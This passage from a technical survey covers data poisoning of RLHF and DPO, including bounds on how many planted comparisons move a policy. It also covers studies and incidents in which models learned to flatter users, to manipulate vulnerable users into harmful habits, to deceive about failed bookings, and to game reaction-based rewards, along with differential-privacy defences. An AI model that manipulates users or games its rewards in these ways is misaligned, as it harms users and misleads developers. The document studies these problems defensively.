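The most detailed theory concerns an adversary who writes whole comparisons. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, start with a target policy and ask how few comparisons the adversary must add to a data set for training to produce a policy within a set distance of it. They make four main assumptions:

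1. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each response's feature vector has a length of at most 1.
2. With a KL penalty, the target and the reference policy are both log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of features, up to a constant for each prompt. Without the penalty, the target always gives the same response to a prompt.
3. The adversary knows the existing data, the reference policy and the training method.
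4. For any desired difference in features, the adversary can write two responses that differ in that way.

Training includes a second penalty, with coefficient λ. In RLHF it pulls the reward weights towards zero, and in DPO it pulls the policy's weights towards those of the reference policy.

The adversary needs more than one comparison because of this second penalty. A comparison whose winner leads by t points pushes the weights with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + e^t), the chance of winning that the reward model still gives the loser. Its total contribution is t/(1 + e^t), which is never more than 0.278. If W is the length of the weight vector that makes the target policy optimal, the penalty pulls back with a strength of λW², so with no existing data, about λW²/0.278 comparisons are enough for RLHF.

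With m existing comparisons, Nika and colleagues prove that RLHF needs no more than

(λW² + 2mW) / 0.278

added ones, rounded up, when each comparison is between single responses. The term in m is there because honest data may pull the other way. If the existing data already lead to the target, the adversary needs to add nothing. A second bound for RLHF grows with β² and with the squared KL divergence of the target from the reference policy, less a tolerance. It gets worse if the existing comparisons leave some combinations of features almost untested. Without a KL penalty, the bound instead contains the number of prompts times the number of possible responses, which makes it hard to apply to a language model.

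For DPO, there is a lower bound as well. If D is the distance between the weights of the target and the reference policy, and s is a tolerance for near misses, the adversary needs at least

λ(D − s)² / 0.278 − m

comparisons, apart from rounding to an even number. With no existing data, an upper bound has the same form but a different tolerance. With existing data, the upper bound grows with m, β and the distance from the policy that honest data alone would produce.

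These constructions add the same comparison repeatedly, except that in DPO the order of the two responses varies. As in the training on moral stories, the copies after the first only push the policy further in the same direction. The number of comparisons needed depends on how far the policy must move and on what resists the move, not on how many bits it takes to describe the target. The theorems don't cover the case where a developer removes duplicates.

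### Comparing RLHF with DPO

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to RLHF, as the target moves further from the reference policy. To see when this holds, suppose the reward model and the policy use the same features. The reward weights that produce the target then have length W = βD. With λ = 1, β = 0.1, D = 10 and no tolerance, the bounds are:

| Existing comparisons | Enough for RLHF | Necessary for DPO |
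|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 360 |
| 100 | 722 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 7,186 | no useful bound |

In the first row, DPO needs 90 times as many comparisons as RLHF. In the second row, the bounds don't settle which method is easier to attack, because RLHF might need far fewer than 722. With 100 existing comparisons, DPO is provably harder to attack only once D exceeds about 22. With 100,000 existing comparisons, the lower bound for DPO is zero or negative until D reaches about 167.

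The large gap in the first row also comes from using the same λ for both methods. In RLHF, λ penalises the reward weights. In DPO, it penalises the policy's weights, which are 1/β times as large for the same reward, so the penalty is 1/β² times as strong, or 100 times at β = 0.1. If a developer matched the two penalties, the counts without existing data would be the same apart from rounding. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that DPO is inherently safer.

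The other assumptions also limit how far the numbers apply to real systems. Developers usually train all the weights of a reward model, so its features change, and Nika and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their attacks are feasible for general models. Real text can't produce every possible difference in features, and an outsider seldom knows the full data set. These limits make the constructions harder to carry out, but they don't show that a real model is safe, since an adversary might succeed with another method. Nika and colleagues also leave for future work attacks that only flip labels and learners with built-in defences.

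*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found experimentally that hundreds of ratings from one ordinary user could be enough to change a small model's factual claims.

### When users reward the wrong thing

Users can also steer a model badly without meaning to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when raters slightly favour responses that agree with them. It proves that training makes agreement with false beliefs more common exactly when, among the reference policy's responses, agreement is positively correlated with exp(r/β), where r is the learned reward.

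Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing responses share one score and all other responses share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, the trained policy agrees 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters prefer agreement. At β = 0.1, it agrees 98% of the time. The effect is smaller if the reference policy is already confident. If it agrees only once in 1,000 responses, the same training at β = 0.1 raises that to about 5%. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

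In an early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models of the time, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with KTO on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model about their problems, and some gave a thumbs up when it encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

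The other 98% of ratings didn't prevent this because they were for different prompts. A policy can depend on everything in the conversation, so it can maximise reward for each group of users separately if something in the conversation distinguishes them. Here, the simulated users' background stories distinguished the groups.

The defences in the study worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In a task where the model had to book tickets but the booking tool failed, the filtering stopped the model from claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. No real users took part, so the study shows what training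 can do with such ratings but doesn't measure how often people give them.

The following year, OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began rolling the update back on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

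OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and to how fresh the model's data were. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from the ratings.

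Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but most of the offline tests looked good, and users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before release. The user trial couldn't make up for that, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people give a thumbs up to flattery in the training data, they will do so in a trial too.

Meta saw related effects when it trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on heart-shaped "Love" reactions from users of its chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of messages received one. Whether a message gets a reaction therefore carries at most 0.011 bits. Even so, a reward model trained on a million examples predicted the reaction rates of ten model versions with a correlation of 0.95. Giving this reward a small weight in training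 raised the reaction rate by 9.7%, and three times that weight raised it by 28%.

Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so when training put too much weight on a reward based on hearts, the model began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely gave them hearts. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a production chatbot, lists similar flaws in thumbs-up data. Users often skipped clarifying questions and rated only the final answer, so the reward model scored long answers above questions. The team stopped optimising such signals directly and used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate responses.

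### Limiting what one user can convey

A developer can defend against a malicious user by capping how much the model can depend on any one person's ratings. Differential privacy does this by adding randomness to training. With a privacy parameter ε, replacing all of one user's ratings can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the guarantee must cover a user's whole contribution. A guarantee that covers only single labels weakens with each label the user adds.

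The guarantee also limits how much information the trained model can reveal. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, prove that someone who already knows everyone else's data can learn at most ε nats about the remaining entry. If that entry is a user's whole contribution, the model reveals at most 1.44ε bits about it, whether the user gave one rating or a thousand. When ε is below 1, the limit falls to 1.44ε² bits.

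| ε | Most bits the model reveals about one user | Largest change in the probability of any outcome: one user | Ten users together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | ×1.1 | ×2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | ×1.6 | ×148 |
| 1 | 1.44 | ×2.7 | ×22,000 |

The last column shows why fake accounts matter. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove that an adversary who changes k items can reduce the expected shortfall from their goal by a factor of at most e^(kε). Suppose each user counts as one item, and honest ratings would lead to a particular false claim in one training run in a million. At ε = 0.1, an adversary would need at least 132 accounts to raise that chance to one in two. In the paper's experiments on simpler models, attacks succeeded once the adversary could change enough items, but they fell short of the theoretical limit.

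The limit of 1.44ε bits applies only to pure differential privacy. Many practical methods use a looser version that lets the guarantee fail with a small probability δ. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) shows that this version does not, in general, usefully limit the total information revealed about a data set. Cuff and Yu recover a limit on the information about a single entry when the number of possible entries is finite, but the limit depends on that number, which is huge for a user with many ratings. Ma and colleagues also find that the looser version protects less well against poisoning.

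Per-user limits also don't correct a bias that most users share. If millions of people each slightly favor flattery in their ratings, the model can learn to flatter without depending much on any one of them, so differential privacy wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o sycophancy episode.

### What the limits cost small groups

The simplest way to provide the guarantee is to flip each label with a set probability. At ε = 1, if a user gives a single label, it stays unchanged with a probability of 73% and carries 0.16 bits. A user who gives 100 labels must split the same ε among them, so each label stays unchanged with a probability of only 50.25%. Together, the 100 labels carry at most 0.0018 bits, about a ninetieth as much as the single label.

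Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging the update over each user's labels, discarding outliers and adding noise only to the combined result. The error from privacy then falls as users give more labels, instead of rising. It is also inversely proportional to the number of users, so it falls faster than ordinary statistical error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Ignoring constants, the privacy error in their bound is larger than the statistical error until there are about d/ε² users, where d is the number of features, or 10,000 users for d = 100 and ε = 0.1. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, also find that privacy adds a separate error term, even when they protect only the reward model and derive the policy from it. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*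 (2026) reports that protecting single records is practical for production-scale models but leaves per-user protection to future work.

More users can reduce the average error, but the cap still applies to every small group of users. Suppose 20 wheelchair users rate a travel assistant that, without their ratings, has a 1% chance of learning to check for step-free access. At ε = 0.1, their ratings can raise that chance to at most 7.4%, no matter how many trips they rate or how strongly they agree. If the model must identify their need among 1,024 equally likely rules (10 bits), and nobody else's ratings provide information about it, at least 70 people would have to rate for the model to learn the rule with certainty. The training method can't make an exception for them because it can't distinguish 20 honest people with an unusual need from 20 accounts run by an adversary.

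Capping each voter's influence has a similar drawback, even without added noise. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies systems in which many people score many items but most items get few scores. It requires that removing one voter change no item's score by more than a fixed amount L, so F malicious voters can move a score by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement, because a single voter can determine the score of an item that nobody else has rated.

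One of the replacements that Allouah and colleagues propose is a median pulled towards zero. If L, the cap on how far one voter can move the result, is 0.1 and five people all give an item a score of 3, its result is 0.5. Thirty people would have to give it a 3 for the result to reach 3. Allouah and colleagues prove that once enough voters have scored each item, their full voting method recovers the preferences that all voters share. They conjecture that no method with such a cap can always recover the preferences of a majority.

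How much influence small groups lose depends on how many accounts one adversary can control. Suppose a developer wants no single adversary to be able to multiply the probability of any outcome by more than 10. If an adversary might run 100 accounts, ε can't exceed 0.023, and 20 honest people can then change a probability by a factor of at most 1.6. If identity checks limit the adversary to five accounts, ε can be as high as 0.46, and the same 20 people can change a probability by a factor of up to 10,000.
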